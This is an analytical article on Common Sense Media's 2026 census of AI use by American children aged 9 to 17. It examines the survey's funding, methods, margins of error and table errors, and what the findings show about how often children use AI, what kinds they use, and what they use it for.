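# The 2026 Common Sense Media census of AI use by tweens and teens

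## Who made the survey and how it was done

The Common Sense Media census of artificial intelligence (AI) use is a survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in the United States. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, released it on 8 June 2026 as the first in a yearly series. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports that 86% of those surveyed use AI in some form and 24% use it daily. More than half of the users have asked AI about their health or body, and many have discussed their feelings or plans for the future with it.

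The 2026 census is a sample survey, not a count of every child. Common Sense Media uses "census" as a series title for such surveys, including *The 2025 Common Sense Census: Media Use by Kids Zero to Eight*, the subject of THE Journal's *Research* (2025). For the 2026 study, researchers questioned about 1,200 children and weighted the answers to represent all children their age in the country. Every percentage is therefore an estimate, and its accuracy depends on how the researchers found the children, what they asked and who declined to take part.

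### Researcher, product rater and campaigner

James Steyer founded Common Sense Media in 2003, and it became known for its ratings and reviews of films, games and apps. He sums up its work as rating, educating and advocating. By 2025 it was a $34 million organisation with about 140 staff, and teachers in more than 91,000 schools used its lessons on digital life, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Common Sense Media Is Fighting for Kids* (2025). It now does all three kinds of work on AI. It grades chatbots for risk, supplies schools with lessons on AI and lobbies for laws on what chatbots may do with children.

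Common Sense Media published the census under the name of a new branch, the Youth AI Safety Institute. It launched the institute on 5 May 2026 to set safety standards for the AI products that children use, test the products and publish the results (Common Sense Media, 2026). *Child safety lab launching 'independent crash testing' for AI tools* (Duffy, 2026) puts the institute's starting budget at $20 million a year. Fieldwork had ended almost six weeks before the launch, so the institute published a survey that its parent organisation had already run. In the press release, Common Sense Media (2026) presents the census as the baseline for future tracking.

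Echelon Insights, an opinion-research firm in Alexandria, Virginia, developed the questionnaire with Common Sense Media and supplied three of the report's six authors. SSRS, a survey company, ran the trial interviews and the national survey. The three academic advisers were Jacqueline Nesi, a psychologist at Brown University; Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan; and Ying Xu of Harvard University. Radesky also sits on the institute's board of advisers.

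### Who paid, and what the organisation wants

AI companies are among the institute's funders. Common Sense Media lists three "industry-related" funders on the institute's website: Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude; the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit side of the company behind ChatGPT; and the image-sharing platform Pinterest. The other funders listed are foundations and financiers. On the same page, Common Sense Media admits that some funders make products that the institute tests.

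The census has a separate list of six funders, none of which is an AI company. They are the Arthur M. Blank Family Foundation, the Bezos Family Foundation, Craig Newmark Philanthropies, Jennifer Caldwell and John H.N. Fisher, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the Siegel Family Endowment. The Bezos foundation and the Caldwell and Fisher family also support the institute.

The parent organisation also earns money from technology companies. Common Sense Media (2024) announced a partnership with OpenAI in January 2024 to produce guidelines and teaching materials. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that OpenAI was one of 21 business partners that together paid about $10 million in 2024, just under a third of Common Sense Media's revenue. Common Sense Media would not say how much of that came from OpenAI.

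Common Sense Media promises in *Partner with us* that partners and funders never influence its ratings, research or policy positions. The institute also bars current employees and affiliates of its funders from its advisory board. The product ratings offer a partial check on these promises. ChatGPT-5 was rated "high risk", Claude "moderate risk" and Grok "unacceptable risk", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*. The makers of ChatGPT and Claude are funders, while Grok's maker is not on the funders' list. In October 2026 the institute gave its worst grade to ChatGPT for Teens, the version that OpenAI had released for young users in August. OpenAI disputes the testing, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, but the institute, led by executive director Tom Siegel, stands by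 it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*. That grade suggests the institute does not go easy on its funders, although Claude, also made by a funder, received the best of the three earlier ratings.

Common Sense Media also has an incentive in the opposite direction, because it campaigns for regulation and alarming figures help a campaign. In 2025 it wrote a California bill, AB 1064, to restrict chatbots for children. OpenAI lobbied against the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation*, Common Sense Media promised to come back "stronger and louder than ever". It then drafted a ballot measure, and OpenAI drafted a rival one. In January 2026 the two merged their proposals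 (Common Sense Media, 2026). According to CalMatters' *OpenAI, childrens' advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026), the joint measure would require companies to estimate users' ages, submit to independent safety audits and keep chatbots from simulating romance with children, but it dropped an earlier ban on minors' use of chatbots capable of sexual talk.

Fieldwork for the census began about ten weeks after that announcement. The results came out while California was still debating the rules. Newsom signed a law on companion chatbots in September 2026, with public support from OpenAI and Pinterest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

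Common Sense Media's leanings could have little effect on the counting, since an outside firm drew the sample, collected the answers and weighted them. They could more easily affect the choice of questions, the labels for the answers and, above all, the publicity. The press release says that children are turning to AI for "unsafe purposes", but the census recorded children's purposes without measuring whether they were safe. The landing page for the census, *A Comprehensive Report on Teens, Tweens, and AI* (2026), includes the statement that AI companionship is unsafe for anyone under 18 in a list of things that "stood out", though this statement comes from the organisation's other research. The full report is a better source for the numbers. It is more careful, and cautions that one survey cannot settle whether AI use makes children lonelier.

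### From a postal address to a child

The SSRS Opinion Panel is a standing group of adults who have agreed to take surveys. SSRS recruits them mainly by drawing addresses at random from the US Postal Service's delivery list, and partly by randomly dialling prepaid mobile numbers. This makes it a probability panel, which nobody can join just by volunteering. Many cheaper online polls rely on people who sign themselves up, who may spend more time online than other people.

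For the census, SSRS selected panel members who took surveys online and had a child aged 9 to 17 at home. It sorted them by preferred language and their children's ages, and gave the kinds of members underrepresented in the panel a higher chance of selection. SSRS emailed a small first batch of invitations from 18 to 20 March 2026 to test the system. It sent the rest through 26 March, when it also sent a reminder.

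Parents answered first. Those who said they had no child in the age range, or who refused consent, went no further. A parent with several eligible children had to pick the one with the most recent birthday. This rule is a simple substitute for random selection, and if parents follow it, it keeps them from choosing the child who is keenest on computers. The child could then answer at once or come back to the survey later. Both parent and child received a payment afterwards.

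Before the survey, SSRS tested the questions on six children aged 9 to 17, whom it found through friends and families. It interviewed them online between 26 February and 1 March. Six interviews are enough to catch a confusing phrase, but they leave at least three of the nine ages untested, and children found this way may read better than most. SSRS then clarified some questions and answer options but left the content largely unchanged.

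The finished survey took a median of about seven minutes. Children completed 1,154 interviews in English and 50 in Spanish, and they could skip questions. SSRS removed ten other interviews, eight because it could not confirm the child's age or gender and two because the child had rushed.

SSRS then weighted the responses, which means it set how many times each child's answers count in the totals. It first gave more weight to children whose parents were less likely to have joined the panel and received an invitation. It then multiplied each weight by the number of children aged 9 to 17 in the household, usually capped at three, because a child with one eligible sibling was half as likely to be selected as an only child. In the last step, called raking, SSRS adjusted the weights to match the sample to a target on one characteristic at a time, and repeated the cycle until all the characteristics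 matched closely. The dozen or so characteristics included the child's age, sex, ethnicity, region and type of school, and the parent's education, home ownership and time online. The targets came from the 2024 American Community Survey, a large government survey, and from the panel's own weighted figures.

SSRS weighted the raw sample because it overrepresented some groups and underrepresented others. Fathers were about 27% of the parents, against a target of roughly 45%, and parents who had not finished high school were under 4%, against a target of about 10%. Most relevant to a survey about AI, 66% of the parents said they were online almost constantly, and weighting reduced that share to about 53%. Children aged 9 to 11, who use AI less than older children, were 40% of the raw sample and about a third after weighting.

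### What the children read before they answered

Children do not all mean the same thing by "AI", so the survey opened with a definition. It began: "AI is a kind of computer program that learns from a lot of information." It went on to say that such programs can answer questions, chat, write, and make pictures, videos, sounds or music. Below that stood five kinds of AI with examples:

- chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Claude or Copilot
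- AI search summaries, the AI-written answers that Google and other search engines show with their results
- image or video generators and editors, such as Midjourney, Sora or Canva AI
- learning tools, such as Khanmigo or the AI in school apps
- writing assistants, such as Grammarly or QuillBot

Children could see this list when they answered the question behind the 86% figure, "How often, if ever, do you use or interact with any type of AI?" The census counts children who gave any answer except "never" as AI users, and those who answered "almost constantly", "several times a day" or "about once a day" as daily users.

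This definition is broad enough to include a child who has never opened a chatbot but has read the summary above a page of search results. In *New data*, Nesi distinguishes children who go to ChatGPT or Gemini on purpose from those who encounter AI while doing things they already did, such as searching Google. The list of examples probably also raised the figure, because a child who would have said no to a bare question about AI may recognise Grammarly or a Google summary and say yes. That answer is correct under the definition, but many readers of the headline will take it to mean something else.

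The list also omits voice assistants, such as Siri and Alexa, and AI companions, which are chatbots that people talk to as a friend, partner or character. A child who uses a companion app could reasonably have counted it as a chatbot, but the census has no separate figure for such apps.

### How wide the margins are

Even a perfectly run sample survey gives slightly different results each time, because chance decides which children end up in it. The margin of error is a measure of this and of nothing else. In 95 of 100 samples drawn in the same way, the estimate would fall within the margin of the true figure. For the census the formula is

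1.96 × √( p(1 − p) × 1.77 / n )

where p is the percentage written as a fraction and n is the number of children who answered. The factor 1.96 comes from the bell curve, 95% of which lies within 1.96 standard errors of the middle.

The design effect of 1.77 measures how much weighting reduces the survey's precision. When a few interviews count heavily, the results depend more on who happened to be interviewed. Fathers with no education beyond high school were 5.5% of the parents in the raw sample but were weighted to represent about 14% to 17%, so each interview from their households counted roughly two and a half to three times. SSRS computes the design effect from the weights w as n∑w² / (∑w)². It is 1 when all the weights are equal and grows as they spread out. A value of 1.77 means that the 1,204 weighted interviews are about as precise as 680 interviews from a simple random sample.

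For the whole sample and a result of 50%, where the margin is widest, the sum is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.77 / 1,204, or about 0.00037. Its square root is 0.0192, and 1.96 times that is 0.038. This is the ±3.8 points that Common Sense Media publishes. Without the design effect it would be ±2.8. Percentages near 0 or 100 have narrower margins and small groups have wider ones:

| Group | Children who answered | Result | Margin of error |
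|---|---|---|---|
| All children | 1,204 | 50% | ±3.8 points |
| All children | 1,204 | 86% | ±2.6 points |
| AI users | 1,032 | 50% | ±4.1 points |
| Chatbot users | 823 | 50% | ±4.5 points |
| Daily users | about 290 | 50% | ±7.7 points |
| Chatbot users who saw something inappropriate | about 140 | 50% | ±11 points |

Allowing for sampling error, the 86% figure could be anywhere from about 83% to 89%. Results for daily users are much less precise. The last row applies to a finding featured in the press release, on how many children told a trusted adult after a chatbot showed them something they felt was not OK. That finding is based on about 140 children.

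The last two group sizes are approximate because they come from applying the published percentages to the totals (24% of 1,204 and 17% of 823). Using a design effect of 1.77 for every group is also an approximation, since each group has its own.

The margin of error is larger still for a difference between two groups. It is the square root of the sum of the two groups' squared margins, which comes to almost 11 points for two groups of 290. In its supplementary tables, Common Sense Media marks which differences between boys and girls, ethnic groups and income bands are statistically significant. It does not do this for differences between daily and occasional users, so readers have to check those themselves.

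### Two response rates

The report contains two response rates that look impossible to reconcile, 84.73% and 4.01%. They have different starting points.

The higher figure is the completion rate. SSRS counts 1,421 invited children, of whom 1,204 finished: 1,204 / 1,421 = 84.73%. Another 135 broke off, 65 came too late because their quota was full, and SSRS removed ten. (Those numbers leave seven children unexplained.)

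The lower figure is the cumulative response rate, which is measured from the first contact with the household. It combines three shares: the people who answered the original recruitment survey, those among them who agreed to join the panel, and those who responded to this survey. By this count, the results represent about four in every hundred people SSRS first approached.

The 84.73% figure for the last of those stages is probably too high. Common Sense Media says in a footnote that 285 panel members, or 6% of the invited sample, were screened out. That implies roughly 4,750 invitations to parents, yet the table starts from 1,421 and shows no one screened out, most likely because it begins only after a parent had replied and agreed. About one in four of the invitations to parents led to a completed interview. If SSRS used the 84.73% to calculate the cumulative rate, then 4.01% is too high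 as well.

A survey with a low response rate can still be accurate. The error from non-response is the share of people who did not answer, multiplied by the gap between them and those who did. At a response rate of 4%, that share is 96%, so the error is nearly as large as the gap. If the children who did not answer use AI at the same rate as those who did, the 86% figure is right. If only 80% of them use it, and weighting does not narrow the gap, the true figure is about 80%, well outside the margin of error of ±2.6 points.

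### What weighting cannot repair

Weighting corrects that gap only to the extent that it stems from characteristics included in the weights. SSRS could adjust for how often parents are online, but it had no target for how strict they are about screens. Parents who keep their children off the internet may also decline a web survey on their behalf, and if many did, the census overstates AI use. Children in homes without internet access are missing from the sample. SSRS adjusts for them by giving more weight to similar families with access, but those families are a doubtful substitute in a survey about the use of online tools.

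The survey invitation went to the parent's inbox, so some children must have answered on a parent's phone with the parent beside them. A 12-year-old in that position has good reason not to mention talking to a chatbot about a private matter. The answers show signs of this reticence. Asked whether a chatbot had ever shown them something that was not OK or not meant for their age, 6% of chatbot users chose "prefer not to say". Of those who said yes, 14% would not say whether they had told an adult. Figures on sensitive uses are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

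Most children can probably remember whether they have ever used ChatGPT, but they have to guess whether they use AI "a few times per month" or "once a week", especially for search summaries that appear without anyone asking for them. Some questions also depend on the child's judgement. A 9-year-old and a 17-year-old have different ideas of what "wasn't okay", so their answers to that question cannot be compared directly. Common Sense Media says that errors from selection, wording and inaccurate reporting could be larger than the sampling margin.

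### Slips in the tables

The report contains a few mistakes that anyone quoting it should know about. The chart of AI types shows 75% for search summaries and 67% for chatbots, and the note below it says these are shares of the 1,032 AI users. The text gives the same percentages as shares of all 1,204 children surveyed. The text is right, because the report elsewhere puts the number of chatbot users at 823, which is 68% of all the children and 80% of the AI users. The statement "67% of AI users have used a chatbot" would therefore be too low by more than ten points.

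The next chart, which shows the AI tool children use most often, has the same wrong base. The 40% figure for ChatGPT is a share of all children, including the 14% who never use AI. Among AI users, it would be about 47%.

The supplementary table for question 9 has a heading about which AI systems children have used, but its rows run from "very hard" to "not at all hard" and its figures are those of question 15, on going a month without AI. Someone evidently pasted in the wrong table, so the report has no breakdown of chatbot or search-summary use by sex, ethnicity or income, though the chart does give one by age. The heading for question 19, on whether a chatbot had ever pointed the child to mental health support, has a smaller error. It gives the base as AI users, but the figures cover only the 823 chatbot users.

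### The waves to come

Common Sense Media plans to repeat the census every year with new groups of children, a design called a repeated cross-sectional survey. It can show whether AI use among 9- to 12-year-olds is rising, as long as the questions and the definition stay the same. Keeping them the same will be hard because a list of example products goes out of date within a year or two, and a longer list in 2027 could raise the figure with no change in behaviour. Small changes, such as a rise from 86% to 89%, would be within the range of chance if the second sample had the same size and design.

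A series of this kind does not follow the same children over time. A 12-year-old who answered in March 2026 will probably not be surveyed again. If daily AI users are lonelier in 2027 than in 2026, the census will not show whether existing users became lonelier or lonely children started using AI.

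## How many young people use AI, which kinds and how often

In the census, 86% of American children aged 9 to 17 said they use AI. This total includes 24% who use it about once a day or more, some of them "almost constantly", as well as 28% who use it weekly, 21% monthly and 13% less than once a month. The other 14% never use it. Only about half (52%) use AI every week.

| Age | Daily | Weekly | Monthly | Less often | Never | Any use |
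|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 | 17% | 27% | 21% | 16% | 19% | 81% |
| 13–15 | 28% | 28% | 20% | 13% | 11% | 89% |
| 16–17 | 30% | 31% | 21% | 10% | 8% | 92% |
| All | 24% | 28% | 21% | 13% | 14% | 86% |

Age affects how often children use AI more than whether they use it. From the youngest group to the oldest, the share using AI at all rises by 11 percentage points, while the share using it daily almost doubles. Most of the increase in daily use comes at the start of the teens. The share using AI daily differs by only two points between 13- to 15-year-olds and 16- to 17-year-olds, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

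The United States has about 37.6 million children aged 9 to 17, so 86% is about 32 million, or between 31 and 33 million after allowing for sampling error. About 9 million use AI daily, and about 5 million never use it. The population estimate starts from *Child population*, a federal table of Census Bureau figures, which projected 23.8 million children aged 6 to 11 and 25.1 million aged 12 to 17 for 2025. Half of the younger group plus all of the older one gives 37.0 million. This is scaled up in proportion because the table projected 70.9 million people under 18, whereas the U.S. Census Bureau's *Populations in All Age Groups Growing in the South* (2026) has 72.0 million for July 2025.

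### Search summaries and chatbots

The survey's broad definition of AI helps explain the 86%. In its press release, Common Sense Media (2026) shortened the question's "use or interact with" to "use", which suggests a more deliberate act. The answers about particular kinds of AI show how much the wording matters. The figures below are shares of all children, including those who never use AI.

| Kind of AI ever used | 9–12 | 13–15 | 16–17 | All |
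|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI search summaries | 67% | 80% | 80% | 75% |
| Chatbots | 58% | 71% | 77% | 67% |
| Image or video generators and editors | 36% | 45% | 46% | 41% |
| Learning tools | 31% | 41% | 47% | 38% |
| Writing assistants | 18% | 37% | 55% | 34% |

Search summaries, which appear without the user asking for them, are the most common kind. Some children probably scroll past them without recognizing them as AI, so more than the reported 75% may have seen one.

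Chatbots are different because a child normally has to open one and type or say something. While 86% of children count as AI users, 67% have ever used a chatbot, so 19 in every 100 count as AI users without having used one. The gap is widest among the youngest. More than a quarter of AI users aged 9 to 12 have never used a chatbot, compared with about one in six of those aged 16 to 17.

Common Sense Media does not report how many children have used only search summaries. That group is at most 19% of children, because 86% have used some kind of AI and 67% have used a chatbot. If search summaries did not count as AI, the share of AI users would be between 67% and 86%.

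The 86% figure covers children reached by AI in any form, so it suits discussions of AI built into ordinary products. For claims about children conversing with AI, the starting point is 67%, though that includes children who tried ChatGPT once and never went back. The 52% and 24% figures are better measures of habit, but they cover every kind of AI, so a child who reads a Google summary each afternoon counts as a daily user. The census has no figure for daily chatbot use. It could not be higher than 24% if children answered consistently, and it is probably lower.

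Nesi, who advised on the census, expects the 86% figure to rise in the next survey. That could happen without any change in children's habits if companies keep adding AI to search engines and apps that children already use. A rise in the chatbot figure would be stronger evidence that behaviour had changed.

### Products and devices

SSRS also asked AI users to name the AI they use most often, in their own words. ChatGPT came first, named by 40% of all children, and Google's products came second with 24%. No other category exceeded 4%:

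- tools for photos, video or design, such as Canva and Sora, and educational tools, at 4% each
- Grammarly, at 3%
- AI in social media, such as Meta's, Grok and Snapchat's, and Microsoft Copilot, at 2% each
- Claude, and voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri, at 1% each

A chatbot tops this list even though search summaries reach more children than chatbots do, probably because "use" makes people think of a program that a child opens on purpose. The Google category combines Gemini, search summaries and Google Lens, which identifies things in pictures, so it doesn't show how many children chose a Google chatbot and how many only read the summaries above their search results.

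Another 3% of all children reported using or interacting with AI, but then gave answers that Common Sense Media classified as not "using" AI or using none. Counting them as non-users would lower the 86% to about 83%. Their answers show that "using" AI and "interacting with" it do not mean the same thing to everyone.

Most AI users (78%) use AI on their own phone, computer or tablet, while 44% use a school device and 26% use a shared family device. Children could choose several answers. Using AI on their own device becomes more common with age, from 64% of AI users aged 9 to 12 to 83% at 13 to 15 and 94% at 16 to 17. School devices are at least as common among users aged 9 to 12 (47%) as among AI users overall, and shared family devices are more common (37%).

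Parents can see what happens on a tablet in the living room more easily than on a school laptop, so the 44% matters for any plan that leaves supervision to families. It does not mean that schools supplied the AI, because SSRS asked which devices children used, and a child can open ChatGPT on a school laptop with or without a teacher's approval. Asked what adults may not know about AI, one child wrote, "They don't know that I use it in school often."

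### Small differences between groups

Common Sense Media describes AI use as similar across sex, ethnicity and income, which is nearly true of the total figure. The share who use AI is 84% among boys and 88% among girls, a difference that the organisation does not mark as statistically significant. By family income, the shares are 86% below $50,000 a year, 87% from $50,000 to $100,000 and 85% above that.

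Ethnicity is the exception. Among Hispanic children, 81% use AI, compared with 88% of White children, 86% of Black children and 87% of children in the combined Asian, multiracial and other group. Common Sense Media's supplementary tables mark the gap between Hispanic and White children as significant. Yet 26% of Hispanic children use AI daily, slightly more than the 24% of all children who do.

Boys are slightly less likely than girls to use AI at all but more likely to use it every day (27% of boys, compared with about one in five girls). With samples of about 600 each, the gap in daily use is close to the largest that chance could plausibly produce.

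The share of AI users who use AI on their own device also varies little with income, from 76% to 81% across the income bands. Users in the richest band are more likely than those in the middle one to use a shared family device (31% versus 20%). But the survey left out homes without internet access, so it is a weak test of whether poorer children are missing out.

### Fun, homework and making things

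Entertainment is the most common purpose. Among AI users, 89% use it for entertainment "or just for fun", including 50% at least weekly and 24% daily. Help with schoolwork follows at 85%, including 48% at least weekly and 21% daily. Three-quarters use AI to create things such as images, videos, stories, music or apps, including 35% at least weekly and 16% daily.

Fun ranks first overall only because of the youngest group. Among AI users aged 9 to 12, 91% use it for fun and 74% for schoolwork. Schoolwork leads among users aged 13 to 15 (91% to 84%) and 16 to 17 (94% to 91%). This helps explain why the ranking differs from the one in Common Sense Media's *The Dawn of the AI Era* (2024), a survey of teenagers that found schoolwork to be the most common use. The census also included children aged 9 to 12, so the difference does not show that teenagers have shifted from schoolwork to fun.

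Teenage girls report less interest in AI as entertainment than younger girls do. At ages 9 to 12, the figures for boys and girls are almost the same, at 91% and 90%. Among teenagers, they are 94% for boys and 80% for girls, a difference well beyond the margin of error.

Most daily users seem to use AI for more than one purpose every day. The 24% of children who use AI daily are about 28% of AI users. Among AI users, 24% use it daily for fun and 21% use it daily for schoolwork. If children's answers are consistent, at least 17% of AI users, or about six in ten daily users, must do both every day.

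About 75% of AI users make things with AI, and the share varies little with age, from 74% to 77% across the three groups. These users are about 65% of all children, but only 41% of all children have used an image or video generator or editor, so the rest must be writing stories, making pictures with a chatbot or using some other tool. One child reported using AI for "making creatures (my personal fave)". The 75% is a poor measure of creative effort because the question does not separate a child who spends an afternoon on a comic from one who types a single line to get a funny picture.

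### What children expect from AI

In the next few years, 52% of children expect AI to affect their lives positively and negatively in equal measure, 26% expect mostly positive effects, 14% mostly negative and 8% none. The share expecting mostly negative effects rises slightly to 17% when children are asked about their adult lives, while the share expecting mostly positive effects stays at 26%.

In the press release, Common Sense Media wrote that "only a quarter" of children expect a positive effect and that most expect a mixed one. The word "only" makes the result sound gloomier than it is, since optimists outnumber pessimists by nearly two to one. The mixed answers are also hard to interpret, because "equally positive and negative" could be the considered opinion of a 17-year-old or a safe choice for a 9-year-old who has never thought about the question.

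Children who use AI more often are more likely to expect it to have mostly positive effects in the next few years. This is the view of 44% of daily users, just over a quarter of weekly users, 20% of monthly users, 14% of those who use AI less often and 8% of those who never do. Even among daily users, the most common answer is that the effects will be mixed. It is unclear whether liking AI leads children to use it more or using it improves their opinion of it.

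Children from poorer families are about as likely to use AI as those from richer families, but less likely to expect it to do them good. In families with incomes below $50,000, 20% of children expect AI to have mostly positive effects in the next few years, compared with 32% in families with incomes of $100,000 or more. Common Sense Media marks this difference as significant.

### Did AI spread faster than social media?

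In the census report, Common Sense Media claims that generative AI "appears to be moving at least as fast, if not faster" than social media did. Two years earlier, its report *The Dawn of the AI Era* described the two as spreading at a similar pace. The newer claim is based on three figures: 73% of online teens used social networking sites in 2009, seven in ten teens had used generative AI by 2024, and 86% of children use AI in 2026. Common Sense Media cautions that these figures are not strictly comparable.

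The 73% figure comes from Pew Research Center's *Social Media and Young Adults* (2010) and covers only teens who went online. Pew found that 93% of teens went online, so the figure is equivalent to about 68% of all teens. The same correction applies to Pew's figure for 2006.

| Date | What young people used | Ages | Share of all in that age range |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2006 | Social networking sites | 12–17 | about 51% |
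| September 2009 | Social networking sites | 12–17 | about 68% |
| 2024 | At least one generative AI tool | 13–18 | about 70% |
| March 2026 | Any AI, including search summaries | 9–17 | 86% |
| March 2026 | Any AI, including search summaries | 13–17 | about 90% |
| March 2026 | Chatbots | 13–17 | about 73% |

The result depends on the starting date. Common Sense Media counts roughly three years from the launch of Facebook to the 2009 figure, and six from the launch of Myspace. Myspace, launched in 2003, is the fairer starting point. Facebook opened to the public in September 2006, and two months later Pew Research Center found that 55% of online teens were on social networks, so most of them must have joined other sites first. The census definition of AI also includes Grammarly, which is more than a decade older than ChatGPT, so the 86% did not all build up after ChatGPT's release in November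 2022.

Chatbots appear to have spread faster among teens than social networking sites did. About three and a quarter years after Myspace appeared, half of all teens used social networking sites. At about the same interval after ChatGPT's release, 73% of teens had used a chatbot. Social networking sites took until about 2011 to reach that level, when Pew Internet found that 95% of teens were online and 80% of those used social media, or 76% of all teens.

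AI's faster spread is weak evidence, however, that children want it more than they wanted social media, because AI is easier to start using. Joining Myspace or Facebook meant creating a profile, while a child can try ChatGPT without an account and see a search summary without doing anything new. Most AI users also have their own device. Pew Research Center found that in 2009 only about three-quarters of families with teenagers had broadband at home.

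Chatbot use in the census is also higher than social networking use was in 2009, even though the children are mostly younger. In the census, 58% of children aged 9 to 12 have used a chatbot. In 2009, 46% of online 12-year-olds, or about 38% of all 12-year-olds, used social networking sites, which asked children under 13 not to register.

The 2024 figure is of little use for measuring how fast teen AI use is growing, because the two surveys used different definitions. The reported share of teens using AI rose about 20 points in under two years, from seven in ten in 2024 to about nine in ten in the 2026 census, but nobody can say how much of that rise comes from the newer survey's longer list of products.

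All these figures measure reach rather than daily use. In 2009, 37% of teens on social networks messaged friends through the sites every day, according to Pew Research Center. That is about a quarter of all teens, and it counts only one activity. In the census, 29% of teens use AI of any kind daily, including search summaries. Chatbots reached teenagers sooner than social networks did, but these surveys show no sign that AI became a daily habit any faster.

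## Health questions, feelings and life advice

SSRS also asked AI users about four uses more personal than fun or homework. Of those users, 57% have asked AI for information or advice about their health or body, 49% have asked for advice on decisions about their future or goals, 40% have practised conversations or social skills with it, and 37% have discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. All four uses become more common with age.

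| Share of AI users who have ever used AI for | 9–12 | 13–15 | 16–17 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information or advice about health or body | 42% | 60% | 75% | 57% |
| Advice on decisions about future or goals | 36% | 54% | 64% | 49% |
| Practising conversations or social skills | 35% | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Discussing feelings or personal problems | 29% | 39% | 48% | 37% |

Use of AI for health questions rises most with age, by 33 points from the youngest group to the oldest, while use for practising conversations rises least, by 15 points. Even at ages 9 to 12, more than a quarter of AI users have discussed their feelings with it.

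### All children, and regular use

These percentages cover only the 86% of children who use AI, so 57% of users is 49% of all children (0.57 × 0.86). The figure is therefore "more than half" of users but only about half of all children.

The percentages also count a child who tried something once. Adding the daily and weekly answers gives a better idea of habit.

| Use | AI users, ever | All children, ever | AI users, weekly or more | All children, weekly or more |
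|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health or body | 57% | 49% | 18% | 15% |
| Future or goals | 49% | 42% | 15% | 13% |
| Practising conversations | 40% | 34% | 15% | 13% |
| Feelings or personal problems | 37% | 32% | 13% | 11% |

About a third of American children aged 9 to 17 have discussed their feelings with AI, but only about 11% do so every week, which is still about 4 million children. More than a third of those who have discussed their feelings with AI do so less than once a month. Children use AI much less regularly for personal matters than for fun and schoolwork, for which about half of AI users use it weekly.

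### Larger gaps by income than by ethnicity

Black and Latino AI users are more likely than White users to have asked AI for most kinds of personal help. Common Sense Media discusses these differences in the main text of its report. The differences between income groups are mostly larger, but they appear only in the supplementary tables.

| Share of AI users | White | Black | Latino | Under $50,000 | $50,000 to $100,000 | $100,000 or more |
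|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health or body | 51% | 63% | 62% | 65% | 58% | 48% |
| Future or goals | 44% | 56% | 58% | 54% | 49% | 44% |
| Practising conversations | 35% | 52% | 48% | 54% | 40% | 30% |
| Feelings or personal problems | 35% | 37% | 45% | 49% | 35% | 28% |

Common Sense Media marks all four differences between Latino and White users as statistically significant. Between Black and White users, it marks only the differences for future plans and practising conversations. The sample includes only about 150 Black AI users, so chance could plausibly produce a gap of up to about 12 points, which is the size of the gap on health.

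The gap between Latino and White children in asking AI about their health shrinks from 11 points to five when all children are counted, not just AI users, because a smaller share of Latino children use AI. About 50% of all Latino children have asked AI about their health, compared with 45% of all White children.

The lowest and highest income bands differ significantly on all four uses. Nearly half of AI users in the lowest band have discussed their feelings with AI, compared with 28% in the highest. Black and Latino families in the United States have lower incomes on average, so income could explain part of the ethnic gaps, but no published table breaks the results down by both income and ethnicity. Boys and girls do not differ significantly on any of the four uses.

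### What counts as a health question

The survey's wording is broad. Seeking information about the body could mean a 10-year-old asking how many bones are in a hand or a 16-year-old asking about contraception or chest pain. "Personal problems" could mean a quarrel over a video game or thoughts of suicide. One child wrote of using AI for "advice on friends or dating or whatever." SSRS did not ask what the topic was, how serious it was, or whether the child acted on the answer.

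Some of these uses would worry few people. Prothero (2026), in *Kids Are Turning to AI Before Adults for Homework Help*, describes Ryleigh Turner, a recent high school graduate who used AI to look up universities and scholarships. Turner was not in the survey, but a child who did the same could truthfully answer yes to its question about the future. Other uses are more troubling. Vilcarino (2026), in *Most Kids Use AI Chatbots, Some Seeking Advice on Sensitive Topics*, reports that a separate survey found many young people turning to chatbots for guidance after confusing or harmful experiences online, some of them sexual.

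It is also unclear which kind of AI the children had in mind, since some AI users have never opened a chatbot. A child who types "why does my knee hurt" into Google and reads the AI summary has technically used AI for health information. It is harder to "discuss" feelings with a search summary, so the 57% for health is more likely than the 37% for feelings to include children who never meant to consult an AI.

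McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) asked a narrower question than the census and found a lower figure. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 said they had sought advice from a chatbot when feeling "sad, angry, nervous, or stressed". Pew Research Center's figure for emotional support is also lower than the one in the census.

### Whom children would ask first

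Children who have used AI for something may still prefer a person. SSRS asked all the children, including those who never use AI, "If given the choice, who would you ask or chat with first" about four subjects.

| Subject | Trusted adult | Friend | AI chatbot | Someone else | No one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health or body | 73% | 8% | 12% | 2% | 5% |
| Feelings or personal problems | 56% | 32% | 5% | 1% | 5% |
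| Future or goals | 75% | 14% | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| Schoolwork | 58% | 15% | 23% | 1% | 2% |

Children are most likely to turn to an adult on every subject. For feelings, friends are the main alternative, and children are as likely to turn to no one as to a chatbot. Health is the only personal subject for which a noticeable share choose a chatbot, and more choose one than choose a friend. That share rises from 9% at ages 9 to 12 to 11% at 13 to 15 and 19% at 16 to 17.

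Daily users are much more likely to ask a chatbot about their health. 27% would go to a chatbot first, with a margin of error of about seven points, and 52% would go to an adult first. Daily users are 24% of all children but more than half of the 12% who would ask a chatbot first. Only about 7% of other children would do so.

Most children who have taken personal matters to AI would still rather start with a person. About 32% of all children have discussed their feelings with AI, but only 5% would choose a chatbot first. Even if all of that 5% have discussed their feelings with AI, at least five in six of the children who have done so would not choose it first. The same calculation for health questions gives at least three in four.

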